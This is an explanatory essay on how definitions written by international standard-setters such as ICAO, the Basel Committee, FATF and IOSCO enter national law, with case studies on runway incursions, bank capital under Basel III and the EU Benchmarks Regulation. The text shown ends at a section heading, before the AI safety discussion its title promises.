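# How terms defined by international standard-setting bodies become binding national law, and what this suggests for AI safety terms

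## How can a definition that binds no one become law?

International standard-setting bodies are organisations and committees that write rules or guidance for national authorities to adopt. Most of their texts bind nobody, but legislators and regulators copy many of them, including definitions, into binding law. For example, on 1 October 2007 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced its own definition of a "runway incursion" with that of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, according to the FAA's *Runway Safety Program* (2008). From that day, an aircraft, vehicle or person wrongly inside a runway's protected area counted as an incursion in the United States even if no other aircraft was nearby, which had not been the case under the old definition.

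ICAO could not have ordered the FAA to make the change, but the FAA had its own reasons for making it. At least 20 definitions of a runway incursion had been in circulation before ICAO settled on one, and a shared definition lets safety staff in different countries compare incidents and look for common causes. The FAA also knew the text well, since it had helped ICAO write it (FAA, *Runway Safety Report*, 2008). International texts often enter national law this way, with officials agreeing on them abroad and then adopting them at home.

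### Why a definition matters more than its length suggests

A definition imposes no duty by itself. Under the drafting convention for the annexes that contain ICAO's standards, a definition has no independent status, but it is part of every standard that uses the term. Changing the definition therefore changes all of those standards at once.

Regulators use definitions to settle whom a rule covers. Rogge (2020), in *Transnational Financial Rulemaking*, gives the example of a "security". American law defines the term by economic reality and includes almost any instrument that amounts to an investment, while the UK's Financial Conduct Authority uses a list. Two regulators could therefore agree to identical principles for securities markets and apply them to different products.

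Definitions also determine what officials count and what people must report. The FAA recorded 370 runway incursions in fiscal year 2007 under its old definition. The FAA's *Annual Runway Safety Report* (2009) gives an estimated 892 for the same year under ICAO's definition. Anti-money-laundering laws typically require a "financial institution" to report suspicious transactions to the authorities, so a payment company that falls just outside the definition need not report a transfer that a competitor covered by it must.

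### Who writes the definitions

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (BCBS) sets standards for bank regulation, above all for how much capital banks must hold against losses. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries established it in 1974. Its 45 members, all central banks or bank supervisors, come from 28 jurisdictions and decide by consensus. Under its *Charter*, the Committee has no supranational authority and its decisions "do not have legal force". Instead, members promise to bring its standards into domestic rules by a date the Committee sets, and to let the Committee review how closely those rules match. A member that cannot copy the text word for word should seek "the greatest possible equivalence". The standards are minimums, so any country may set stricter rules. The Committee also issues guidelines, which elaborate the standards, and notes on sound practices,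 which mostly describe what banks and supervisors already do.

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) does similar work in securities markets. Eleven regulators from North and South America formed it in 1983 from an older regional association, and regulators from France, Indonesia, Korea and the United Kingdom joined a year later. Its best-known text is the *Objectives and Principles of Securities Regulation*. IOSCO has no treaty, but its members pledge to implement the standards at home as far as they are able. Its *By-Laws* list "implementing common standards" among its aims and provide for ordinary, associate and affiliate members, of whom only ordinary members vote in the Presidents Committee. Zaring (2005), in *Informal Procedure, Hard and Soft, in International Administration*, stresses that regulators founded both IOSCO and the Basel Committee themselves and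 govern them through flexible by-laws, and that a self-regulatory body such as a stock exchange can sometimes hold IOSCO membership.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) writes standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. The G7 governments set it up at their 1989 Paris summit. Its members are whole jurisdictions, whereas those of the Basel Committee and IOSCO are agencies. FATF has 38 member jurisdictions, including Russia, whose membership it suspended in February 2023, and two member organisations, the European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council. Nine regional bodies extend the system to most of the rest of the world. FATF first issued its main text, the Recommendations, in 1990 and fully revised it in 1996, 2003 and 2012. The closing part of FATF's *Mandate* (2019) disclaims any intention to create legal rights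 or obligations, but the document also commits member jurisdictions to "fully implement" the Recommendations and to undergo evaluations that FATF publishes.

ICAO has a firmer legal basis, the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which states signed in Chicago in 1944 and 193 states have now joined. Its Council, made up of elected member states, adopts standards and recommended practices and attaches them to the Convention as annexes. Under Article 37, states undertake to work towards the highest practicable uniformity. Article 38 lets a state depart from a standard it finds impracticable if it notifies ICAO of the difference. A standard therefore applies to a state by default unless the state gives notice.

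That duty does not apply to everything ICAO publishes. The definition of a runway incursion is in ICAO's procedures for air traffic management, which have a lower status, and a state can keep a different definition without filing an Article 38 notice. New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission once had to recommend that the country's aviation regulator adopt ICAO's definition, according to a safety recommendation on the commission's website. So even with a treaty, someone in the country still had to decide whether to adopt the definition.

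### Soft law, hard law and hardening

Lawyers call texts like the Basel standards soft law because states and regulators are expected, but not legally required, to follow them. Hard law means statutes, regulations and treaties. *The Hardening of Soft Law in Securities Regulation* (Karmel and Kelly, 2009) distinguishes the two by whether the text is binding. Soft law hardens when a non-binding text, or a single term in it, becomes binding national law.

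Turner (2015), in *The Financial Action Task Force*, treats the hardness of law as a matter of degree, depending on how formally officials adopted a text, how concrete it is and how strongly people expect enforcement. Rogge suspects that the distinction between hard and soft law has become outdated for financial rules, because states adhere to norms for economic, political and even moral reasons, whatever the norms' legal form. This seems right as an account of how governments behave, since a finance ministry awaiting a FATF evaluation does not feel free to ignore the Recommendations. But the distinction is still more useful for tracing a definition, because a court can fine a bank only under the national text, and the national text is where the wording changes.

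Karmel and Kelly point to speed, flexibility and expertise as reasons for writing non-binding rules, and think treaties take far too long for most problems in capital markets. Turner adds that legislatures, especially in powerful countries, do not like to cede control. But Karmel and Kelly also worry about people who have no say in the drafting, and about American agencies making treaty-like agreements outside the constitutional process for treaties. Zaring found that rights to participate were fairly broad across rich countries and much narrower for developing ones.

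Writers disagree about whether soft law works. Turner regards FATF's reach, which he puts at more than 190 jurisdictions, as strong evidence that financial regulation can do without treaties. *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance* (2023), a book chapter on why the Basel system survived the financial crisis of 2007–08, is much more pessimistic. Because departing from a Basel standard carries no legal penalty, domestic interests that lost in the negotiations can still get their way during implementation, and countries with no seat on the Committee may implement its standards half-heartedly. Many of the commentators cited there blame the failures before the crisis more on poor national implementation than on poor drafting. Some of this disagreement disappears if the spread of a text is separated from its application, since soft law seems to spread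 standards well but doesn't reliably get countries to apply them.

### The routes into law

A term can reach national law in several ways, and most successful terms use more than one.

The most formal route is a treaty that obliges countries to follow a body's standards unless they opt out, as with ICAO. The opt-outs are public. The FAA, for instance, lists where US rules differ from ICAO's annexes in the country's Aeronautical Information Publication, the official reference manual for pilots and airlines.

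In transposition, a legislature writes the international standard into a statute or an EU regulation. The European Parliament and Council did this in a 2013 regulation that adopted much of Basel III, the package of bank rules that followed the financial crisis. However, *Between a Soft and a Hard Place* (Popa Tache and Săraru, Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) observes that Basel III often entered national legislation without significant parliamentary debate.

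Often the legislature doesn't need to vote, because it long ago gave rule-making power to a regulator that helped write the international standard. The FAA changed its definition this way. Karmel and Kelly cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, an IOSCO member, which has adopted rules codifying best practices IOSCO had established. This is probably the quickest route, because the people who must approve the national rule have already agreed to the international standard.

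Lawmakers can refer to a standard instead of copying it into the law. A static reference adopts the standard as it stood on a given date, so later revisions do not change the law. American rules on dangerous goods, for example, incorporate a specified edition of ICAO's technical instructions for air cargo, and the transport department has to make a new rule to adopt the next edition. A dynamic reference adopts the standard along with any later amendments. In January 2024, the UK government redefined a "high-risk third country" in its money-laundering regulations as any country on FATF's lists, as updated from time to time. Previously, it kept its own schedule of countries and amended it by new regulations when FATF's lists changed.

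Under a static reference, a faulty definition stays in national law even after the international body has fixed it. A dynamic reference brings in the correction at once, but it would bring in a new mistake just as fast. It also lets an outside body change national law without parliament seeing the change.

Peer review puts pressure on governments that have not yet acted, or have acted badly. In a FATF mutual evaluation, which Turner describes as a year-long process, experts visit the country and draft a report grading it against each Recommendation. They send the draft to the government under review and to other members before the FATF plenary adopts and publishes it. FATF also publishes a black list of "High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action" and a grey list of "Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring". In December 2022, facing a possible listing, South Africa amended five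 statutes in a single act and put a definition of "beneficial owner" into its Companies Act. FATF still grey-listed it two months later, and removed it in October 2025. FATF can also put pressure on countries that want to join. Indonesia worked through an action plan to fix the gaps its evaluation had identified before FATF admitted it as its fortieth member. The Basel Committee also publishes grades, but it has no equivalent of the grey list.

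The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank spread standards to countries that had no part in writing them. *The Global Financial Crisis and the Financial Stability Board* (Arner and Taylor, 2009) dates this change to the 1990s, when standards agreed among a small group of countries became a framework for everybody; at their 1996 Lyon summit, the G7 governments asked the IMF, the World Bank and the Basel Committee to produce standards for developing and emerging economies too. IMF and World Bank staff now assess countries' financial sectors, using FATF's methodology for money laundering. Loans can also come with commitments to meet standards. In its December 1997 programme with the IMF, South Korea undertook to set a timetable for all its banks to meet or exceed the Basel standards, more than a decade before it joined the Basel Committee.

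A model law is a text that an international body drafts as a statute for parliaments to enact with as few changes as possible. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law published one on cross-border insolvency in 1997. Congress enacted a version in 2005 as Chapter 15 of the US Bankruptcy Code. Chapter 15 includes the model law's term "center of main interests", which American judges now have to interpret.

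Pressure also comes from the market. If a country has a reputation for ignoring a standard, foreign banks may drop its banks as customers, insurers may charge more and investors may want a higher return. Arner and Taylor mention that following international standards can benefit a government's credit rating. Sometimes states apply the pressure themselves. According to Rogge, Japan and Germany opposed common capital requirements during the talks that led to the first Basel accord, of 1988. Progress was slow until the United States and the United Kingdom agreed a set of rules between themselves and threatened to close their markets, including London and New York, to foreign banks that did not comply. The other countries then accepted a multilateral deal, which was formally non-binding but which Japan could hardly refuse.

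Finally, one standard can cite another. FATF's Recommendation 26, on the supervision of financial institutions, relies on the core principles of the Basel Committee, IOSCO and the insurance supervisors' association. A country that wants a good rating from FATF therefore has a reason to follow principles that FATF did not write.

### What can happen to a term on the way

International drafters often settle for loose definitions, partly because dozens of countries have to agree on them. A definition may leave doubt about what it covers because it is vague or too broad, lacks a term it needs, or gives a figure only as an example. National officials then have to make it precise, and they may do so differently from one country to another.

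The result can be distortion, a change in what the term covers or does between the international text and national practice, even when the definition's wording stays the same. The FAA's *Runway Safety Program* (2010), an internal order, repeats ICAO's definition of a runway incursion, which applies to any occurrence "at an aerodrome". A few lines earlier, the order equates "aerodrome" with an airport that has an operating control tower, and counts only towers that the FAA runs or contracts out. ICAO's own "aerodrome" includes any area meant for the arrival and departure of aircraft, so the FAA's meaning excludes thousands of small American airfields. The reason may be practical, since the order is about the FAA's own programme and an airfield without a tower has no controller to report anything. Still, comparing American totals with those of a country that had kept the wider meaning would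 be misleading, and the difference would not be apparent from the definition.

Mock compliance, which means adopting the words of a standard without applying them in practice, is harder to spot. The political scientist Andrew Walter made the phrase familiar in his work on how East Asian governments took up Western financial standards after the 1997 crisis. A reviewer who reads only statutes will miss it. FATF's ministers describe their organisation as the first global standard-setter to assess how effectively countries apply their rules as well as whether they have them.

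Lock-in occurs when a term stays in use because changing it is more trouble than living with its faults. The 2023 chapter on the Basel Committee argues that this applies to the whole Basel system, because officials find it easier to revise what exists than to replace it. The same logic should hold for single terms. Once firms have built their reporting systems around a definition, courts have ruled on it and other statutes have adopted it, a new definition has to be much better to be worth the trouble. A dynamic reference spares the legislature that trouble, but not the firms. Even in its fairly painless switch of 2007, the FAA had to recategorise three earlier years of incidents under the new definition to keep a usable trend line, and its figures for those years are only estimates.

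## What happened to Basel's definition of bank capital in national law?

When the FAA adopted ICAO's definition of a runway incursion, its count more than doubled, although the runways were no more dangerous. Bank regulators can likewise change a bank's reported capital by redefining the term, even if the bank's finances stay the same. The consequences are more serious, because a bank whose reported capital falls below the minimum may have to raise money, stop paying dividends or close.

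A bank's capital is the part of its funding that can absorb losses while the bank still repays its depositors and lenders. It consists mainly of the money shareholders put in and the profits the bank has kept. The bank lends this money out with the rest of its funding rather than setting it aside as cash. To judge whether a bank has enough capital, regulators divide it by the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which safe assets count for less than risky ones.

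### One bank, three ratios

A bank might have assets of 160, made up of 20 in government bonds, 80 in home loans, 58 in business loans and 2 in deferred tax assets. A deferred tax asset is a tax saving the bank expects to make later, for example by setting past losses against future profits, so it is worth nothing if those profits never come. The first Basel accord weights the bonds of rich governments at 0%, home loans at 50% and the bank's other assets at 100%, so its risk-weighted assets are 0 + 40 + 58 + 2 = 100.

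The bank funds all this with 152 of deposits and borrowing, 6 of common equity (shares and retained profits) and 2 of hybrid securities, which pay investors like debt but have some features of shares.

| What counts as capital | Capital | Risk-weighted assets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common equity and hybrids | 8 | 100 | 8.0% |
| Common equity only | 6 | 100 | 6.0% |
| Common equity minus deferred tax assets | 4 | 98 | 4.1% |

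Risk-weighted assets fall to 98 in the last row because the regulator does not apply a risk weight to an asset it has already subtracted from capital. The bank has the same loans, depositors and shareholders in every row, but its ratio has halved. It began with twice the 4% of core capital that the first accord required and now falls below the 4.5% minimum that Basel III sets for the narrowest kind of capital.

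### Tier 1 from 1988 to the crisis

The Basel Committee published its first accord in July 1988 and divided capital into two tiers. Tier 1, or core capital, consisted of common shares, disclosed reserves such as retained profits, and perpetual preferred shares on which the bank never has to make up a missed dividend. Tier 2 included weaker items, among them some subordinated debt and 45% of the unrealised gains on a bank's shareholdings. These gains mattered a great deal to Japanese banks. By the end of 1992, banks were to have total capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets, with at least half of it in Tier 1.

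The Tier 1 list was short, and its drafters did not provide for securities that bankers would design specifically to qualify. They told banks to subtract goodwill but did not mention deferred tax assets.

American regulators made the best-known addition to Tier 1. In October 1996 the Federal Reserve allowed bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, to count trust preferred securities as Tier 1 capital. The holding company set up a trust, which sold preferred securities to investors and lent the proceeds to the holding company as long-term subordinated debt. The company could deduct the interest on this debt for tax purposes and still count the money as core capital. It could defer payments for up to five years but still owed them afterwards. The 1988 accord had excluded cumulative preferred shares, whose unpaid dividends also accumulate, from Tier 1. The Fed limited trust preferred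 securities and cumulative preferred shares together to 25% of a holding company's Tier 1.

Hybrids were spreading in other countries too, and in October 1998 the Committee responded with a press release. It accepted "innovative" instruments in Tier 1, capped them at 15% of Tier 1 capital and said that common equity should be the predominant form of core capital. The Committee was following national practice, but its cap was lower than the Fed's 25% limit. The Fed kept that limit. In a March 2005 rule, it said it expected internationally active holding companies to stay within 15%, and it gave the industry until 2009 to meet the revised limits.

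Japan added to bank capital through accounting. Japanese banks began booking deferred tax assets, which are expected future tax savings, around the financial year that ended in March 1999, and their regulator let the resulting equity count as Tier 1 without a cap. American banks could count such assets only up to what they expected to use within a year or 10% of Tier 1, whichever was less. By 2003 deferred tax assets made up roughly half of the Tier 1 capital of Japan's major banks. In May of that year, Resona Bank's auditors accepted only three years of expected tax savings where the bank had counted five. Resona's capital ratio dropped to about 2%, and the government put in almost 2 trillion yen. The ratio fell because the auditors had become less optimistic about an item that regulators elsewhere would have mostly excluded, not because of sudden new loan losses. Japan's regulator later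 capped deferred tax assets for the major banks at 40% of Tier 1 from March 2006 and 20% from March 2008.

These are distortions in the sense that "Tier 1" came to cover different things in different countries while the label and the 4% minimum stayed the same. They are hard to call breaches, because the accord was not legally binding and had no text on deferred tax assets.

The problem with counting hybrids as Tier 1 capital became apparent in the crisis of 2007–09. Holders of hybrids were supposed to share losses, but banks were reluctant to skip payments for fear of looking weak, and governments often put in money before those investors lost any. Investors stopped looking at Tier 1 and calculated common equity themselves. Common equity only had to be the larger part of Tier 1, so a bank could meet the 1988 standard with common equity of little more than 2% of its risk-weighted assets.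 GAO's *Bank Capital Reforms* (2014), a study by the US Congress's audit office, concluded that many American and international banks had lacked capital of sufficient quality and quantity.

### Common Equity Tier 1

In Basel III, issued in December 2010, the Committee acknowledged that inconsistent national definitions of capital had been part of the problem. It tightened Tier 1 but relied mainly on a new, narrower term, Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1), which consists mainly of common shares and retained earnings, after deductions. To qualify, a share must meet 14 criteria. For instance, its holders must come last in a liquidation, and the bank must be free to pay them no dividends. Banks need CET1 of at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, Tier 1 of 6% and total capital of 8%. Basel III adds a "conservation buffer" of 2.5%, also in CET1, and a bank that dips into it faces limits on dividends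 and bonuses.

The Committee also closed the gap that Resona had exposed. Banks must now subtract from CET1 any deferred tax assets that depend on future profits. Some that arise from timing differences between tax and accounting rules are exempt and can count up to 10% of CET1. From 2013, older hybrids gradually lost their status as capital.

The US Congress had moved first on trust preferred securities. An amendment by Senator Susan Collins to the Dodd-Frank Act, passed in July 2010 in response to the financial crisis, removed them from the Tier 1 capital of larger holding companies in three annual steps starting in January 2013. Companies with assets under $15 billion could keep counting those they had already issued. For the larger companies, this reversed the Fed's 1996 decision to allow the securities in Tier 1, almost twenty years after it was made.

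### How the Committee checked the copies

Basel III took effect in both the EU and the United States on 1 January 2014. In the EU, the Capital Requirements Regulation (CRR) contains the definition of capital and binds banks directly. The Basel Committee reviewed both sets of rules that year under its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme, begun in 2011, and published the results on 5 December. A Canadian supervisor led the EU review, with experts from six other non-EU jurisdictions, and the head of Switzerland's financial regulator led the US review.

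The Basel Committee's reviewers compared domestic rules with the Basel text clause by clause. For each difference they could quantify, they estimated the effect on banks' reported capital ratios. The Committee's *Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014) for the EU used a sample of 20 banks, including all 14 EU banks that the Committee classed as globally systemically important. The EU had to show that a difference was immaterial, and rules stricter than Basel's did not offset weaker ones.

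There were four grades:

- **Compliant** means that the rules meet every minimum provision and the reviewers found no material differences.
- **Largely compliant** means that the rules miss only minor provisions, with limited effect on financial stability or fair competition between countries.
- **Materially non-compliant** means that the rules miss key provisions, or that the differences could materially change capital ratios.
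- **Non-compliant** means that the country has not adopted the rules, or that the differences could have a severe effect.

In October 2025 the Committee renamed the third grade "partially non-compliant", for clarity.

Of the EU's 14 components, eight were compliant and four, including the definition of capital, were largely compliant. The rules on credit risk for banks that use their own risk ratings were materially non-compliant. The rules on counterparty credit risk, the risk that the other side of a derivatives contract defaults, were non-compliant because the EU had exempted certain derivatives from the credit valuation adjustment (CVA), a capital charge that covers losses when the other side becomes less creditworthy. The overall grade was materially non-compliant.

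The United States did better, with an overall grade of largely compliant in the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States* (2014). The assessment rated seven of 13 components compliant, four largely compliant and two materially non-compliant. One of those two was securitisation, the bundling of loans into securities. Basel's method relied on credit ratings, but the Dodd-Frank Act had forbidden American regulators to use ratings in their rules, so they had to write a substitute.

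These grades do not rank the banks by safety. The reviewers did not check whether banks followed the rules or supervisors enforced them, so they could detect distortion but not mock compliance. The EU pointed out that every bank in its sample was still well capitalised after its capital was adjusted for the differences.

Timing seems to have affected the grades too. On 18 November 2014, less than three weeks before the Basel Committee published its *Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014) for the United States, the US agencies proposed amendments that filled gaps in their rules on banks' own credit ratings. The Committee extended its cut-off date to take these into account, and the assessment says the grade for that component would otherwise have been lower. The EU also fixed a number of points during its review, but the two worst findings against it concerned legislation that only the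 European Parliament and the Council could change, while the US agencies could amend their own rules.

### What the EU said in reply

The EU's written response is unusually useful for anyone interested in definitions, because it disputes what several of the Basel terms mean.

One dispute was about insurers owned by banks. When a bank invests in an insurer, both may count the same money as capital, so it covers two sets of risks. Supervisors call this double gearing. Basel III requires banks to subtract large holdings of this kind, above a threshold, from their capital, or to consolidate the insurer fully, treating the two as a single business. EU law let supervisors waive the subtraction if the group met the capital requirements in the EU's separate law on financial conglomerates.

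The Committee had addressed the point in a list of frequently asked questions (FAQ) in December 2011, six months after the European Commission drafted its regulation. Under the FAQ, a bank that chose consolidation had to show, in every reporting period, that the result was at least as conservative as subtraction. The EU replied that consolidation was an equivalent alternative under the agreed text, that subtraction was "crude", and that the FAQ had added a requirement after the agreement was made. The reviewers recorded the complaint that the Committee had skipped its proper process for standards, but held that the FAQ was current agreed policy, which all members were expected to implement.

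The EU seems to have had a point about procedure, since an FAQ is an odd place to put a new condition, but its case on substance was weaker. If consolidation were equivalent to subtraction, the condition would make no difference to banks, yet the reviewers found a material difference for two banks, both in the same euro-area country. The waiver is still in EU law. Bankers call it the Danish Compromise because the Council agreed to it under Denmark's presidency in 2012.

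The second dispute was over the words "fully secured". Basel gave home loans a low risk weight of 35% if property fully secured them with a substantial margin. EU law let a bank split a loan, so that the part up to 80% of the property's value got the 35% weight and the remainder got 100%. For a loan of 95 on a house worth 100, risk-weighted assets would be 80 × 0.35 + 15 × 1.00 = 43. If the whole loan failed the "fully secured" test and got the 100% weight, they would be 95.

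The EU argued that the Basel text did not prevent one part of a loan from being fully secured when another part was not, and that the secured part would be equally well protected in a default whether or not it belonged to a larger loan. In 2014 the reviewers disagreed, because some of the safety margin behind the secured part would then come from the lending bank and not from the borrower or another lender. They added that repayments would shrink the riskier part first, which would lower the capital charge faster than with two separate loans. They called this practice, known as loan-splitting, a material departure from the spirit of the standard. In 2017, in the final part of Basel III, the Committee made loan-splitting a permitted option but set a stricter limit, so that the low risk weight applies only up to 55% of the property's value.

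The other two replies concerned CET1 itself. The EU had copied the 14 criteria but left out the requirement that the instruments be "common shares", because the term has no consistent meaning in European company law. The reviewers judged this an immaterial deviation, since everything that EU supervisors had approved was in practice ordinary shares, apart from the shares of mutually owned banks and state aid, which Basel III also allows. The omission seems sensible, because the criteria already determine what qualifies, and a label whose meaning varies between member states would have added more doubt than protection.

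Mutually owned banks, which belong to their members, were harder to assess. Basel III allows some flexibility for their shares but does not set a limit. At one banking group, the reviewers found cooperative banks marketing shares as redeemable and as not absorbing losses in a liquidation, which is close to the opposite of what CET1 is for. The EU answered that the Basel text lets local authorities decide whether an instrument is equivalent, so the reviewers should have deferred to EU legislators. With no written limit to grade against, the reviewers left the issue out of the grade and asked the Committee to clarify how much flexibility was acceptable.

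The EU responded differently to its lowest grade. It accepted that its exemptions from the CVA charge deviated from the Committee's standard, but argued that it made little sense to change the law while the Committee was rewriting that standard. The Committee has since finished its revision, but the EU has kept the exemptions.

Some deviations did not depend on interpretation. To support lending to small and medium-sized businesses, the EU multiplied the capital requirement for such loans by 0.7619, or 8 divided by 10.5. This almost exactly cancels the increase from 8% to 10.5% that the conservation buffer would have brought. The reviewers found this deviation material under both methods of measuring credit risk. The discount raised banks' capital ratios by reducing risk-weighted assets, the denominator, and left the definition of capital unchanged.

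### Which banks are "internationally active"?

The Committee writes its standards for "internationally active banks". The phrase goes back to the 1988 accord, and the Committee has never defined it.

The EU extended Basel's rules beyond internationally active banks. The CRR applies to all banks and almost all investment firms in the EU. In 2014 that included about 8,000 banks, of which only a limited number of the largest did much business outside the EU. European legislators wanted a single rule book for the single market, because a bank in one member state competes with banks in others even if it does not operate abroad. Applying the CRR to all banks also brought Basel's rules to EU countries with no seat on the Basel Committee. But the same rules now had to suit both global trading banks and village cooperatives, which the reviewers described as the main challenge for the EU. Some of the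 pressure for exceptions, such as those for mutual shares, came from banks that Basel's rules were never meant for.

American regulators turned the phrase into numerical thresholds. They required "core banks", those with at least $250 billion in total assets or at least $10 billion in foreign exposure, to use Basel's advanced methods. Other banks followed simpler parts of the American rules. The second threshold measures international activity, but the first measures only size, so a domestic bank could be a core bank. In 2019 regulators replaced these thresholds with four categories. Category I contains the American banks of global systemic importance, and Category II contains mostly those with at least $700 billion in assets or $75 billion in cross-border activity.

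A bank's category can also change what counts as its capital. Banks outside the top two categories may leave unrealised losses on certain bonds out of their CET1. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets, left out about $1.9 billion of such losses at the end of 2022, so its published ratio was higher than a Category II bank's would have been with the same bonds. It failed the following March. Counting the losses would probably not have saved it, since depositors withdrew their money within days and the bank had much larger losses on bonds that no bank had to mark down.

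The 2014 reviewers found the EU's scope compliant and listed scope among the US components that complied or largely complied. Both findings could be right because reviewers cannot measure a deviation from an undefined term, and countries may always cover more banks than Basel requires.

### Where Basel III stands in late 2026

The Committee completed Basel III in December 2017, mostly by changing how banks measure risk. It added an output floor, which stops a bank that uses its own models from reporting risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. The Committee asked its members to apply the package from January 2022, then moved the date to January 2023 when the pandemic came. The EU, the UK and the United States all missed the new date.

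American regulators first proposed rules in July 2023 for all banks with $100 billion or more in assets. Banks campaigned hard against them. On 19 March 2026 the agencies started again, with what Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) calls a second full attempt. According to Debevoise (2026), another law firm, the new approach to measuring risk would apply to Category I and II firms, and the market risk rules would apply to any firm that trades enough. Within three years, American regulators have therefore lowered and then raised the threshold in their proposals for the banks Basel is mainly meant for, although the Committee did not change its text.

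The agencies have not adopted the final rules. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected a vote by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). The rules would take effect two calendar quarters after adoption, according to Fox Rothschild's *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules*. If the vote happens when Bowman expects, that would be around the middle of 2027. The rules are looser than the first attempt. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* uses the regulators' estimates to calculate the combined effect of these and other recent capital rules. Banks would need less Tier 1 capital than before, with a reduction of 5.6% for some types of bank and up to 7.9% for others.

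The UK's final rules take effect on 1 January 2027, except those for banks' own market risk models, which take effect a year later. *PS1/26* (2026), a policy statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's bank regulator, attributes an earlier one-year delay to uncertainty over when other major jurisdictions would act and to concern for competitiveness and growth. It also moves the definitions of terms such as "probability of default" from legislation into the regulator's rulebook. That should make future corrections easier, because the regulator can amend its rulebook without waiting for ministers or Parliament.

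The EU is formally ahead in implementing Basel III. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*, of 4 June 2026, states that since 1 January 2025 the EU has fully implemented every Basel III standard except the market risk rules. "Fully" is an overstatement, because the CVA exemptions and the discount for small businesses remain. The Commission had already postponed the market risk rules for two years. Under the measure it adopted on 4 June, they are due to start on 1 January 2027, and the Parliament and the Council had up to six months to object.

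The EU's bank risk capital rules legally apply, but until the end of 2029 a multiplier offsets the extra capital they would require. AFME (2026), the lobby group for Europe's large financial firms, welcomed the measure in almost those terms, while Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) describes it as a delay. The measure comes close to mock compliance, though the Commission has been open about it and says it is waiting to see what the US and UK do.

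The Commission may not go back to the original text even then. *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that the Commission planned to start work later in 2026 on permanent changes to the market risk rules, to keep European banks level with American ones. The output floor raises the same problem, because the EU has written it into law and American regulators have rejected it. *Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026) says this leaves the EU with "some difficult decisions to make".

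## What happened when the EU turned IOSCO's benchmark principles into law?

In the Basel cases, governments softened or postponed an international standard as they wrote it into law. The EU instead kept most of the breadth of IOSCO's definition of a financial benchmark and added licences, fines and a ban on using unlicensed benchmarks. It then spent years postponing parts of the law before cutting it back.

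A financial benchmark is a published number that people use to calculate payments or judge an investment. A mortgage might charge a benchmark interest rate plus two percentage points, and an index fund might promise to match the return of a stock market index. The parties to a contract can use a benchmark instead of renegotiating a price every few months, but they have to trust whoever produces the number.

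### The LIBOR scandal

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was the benchmark for loans and derivatives worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Each working day, a panel of large banks estimated the interest rate they would pay to borrow from other banks. The organisers dropped the highest and lowest estimates and averaged the rest. The banks also held contracts whose value depended on the result. On a contract that pays three months' interest on $10 billion, a hundredth of a percentage point changes the payment by $250,000, so traders asked the colleagues who submitted the estimates to raise or lower them. Some banks also gave low estimates during the financial crisis to look healthier than they were.

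In June 2012, American regulators fined Barclays $200 million and British regulators fined it £59.5 million. In December, they fined UBS $700 million and £160 million respectively. By the following February, fines on three banks totalled more than $2.6 billion, according to IOSCO's *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013).

IOSCO had set up a task force on benchmarks in September 2012. According to the trade publication Hedgeweek, its chairs were Gary Gensler and Martin Wheatley. Gensler led the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which had imposed the American fines, and Wheatley had reviewed LIBOR for the UK government. The task force consulted the public twice and published 19 principles on 17 July 2013. They cover conflicts of interest, data quality, calculation methods and accountability. One requires a benchmark to be based on an active market with observable transactions,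 which would have ruled out a rate based only on banks' guesses.

IOSCO called its definition of a benchmark "very broad". During the consultation, FESE (2013), the association of European stock exchanges, warned that the draft definition of a "submitter" could cover share indices, which use public prices rather than estimates. IOSCO responded by excluding data from regulated exchanges from its definition of a "submission". Share indices remained benchmarks, but the strictest principles no longer applied to most of them.

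### Two definitions of a benchmark

The EU's Benchmarks Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2016/1011* (2016), first defines an "index" and then defines a benchmark as an index that people use in certain ways.

| | IOSCO, 2013 | EU, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of number | "prices, estimates, rates, indices or values" | "any figure" |
| Who can see it | "users", whether or not they pay | "the public" |
| How it is produced | Periodically, by a formula, another method or an assessment | Regularly, by a formula, another method or an assessment |
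| What lies behind it | An "interest", such as a commodity, currency, share, interest rate or another index | Assets or prices, "or other values or surveys" |
| Use in payments | Sums due under loans and other financial contracts or instruments, or the price or value of an instrument | Sums due under a "financial instrument" or "financial contract", or the value of an instrument |
| Use in measuring performance | Performance of any financial instrument | Performance of an investment fund, for tracking, choosing assets or calculating fees |

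The two definitions are worded similarly but differ slightly in what they cover. A rainfall index that settles a traded weather derivative is a benchmark in the EU, because legislators wanted the definition to depend on how people use a number rather than on the data behind it. Rainfall does not fit easily into IOSCO's list of interests. An interest rate that appears only in loans to companies is a benchmark for IOSCO but not for the EU, because the EU's term "financial contract" covers only consumer credit and mortgages. The EU's "financial instrument" must also trade on a European market or through certain dealers.

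The IOSCO principles and the EU regulation both exclude the price of a single share, official statistics such as inflation, and the settlement prices that clearing houses use to manage their own risks. The regulation also exempts central banks, journalists who merely report a benchmark, and providers who could not reasonably have known that anyone was using their index as a benchmark.

The EU broadened IOSCO's definition only slightly, and in some respects narrowed it. The larger change was in the consequences for a provider whose index met the definition.

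### From recommended practice to licence

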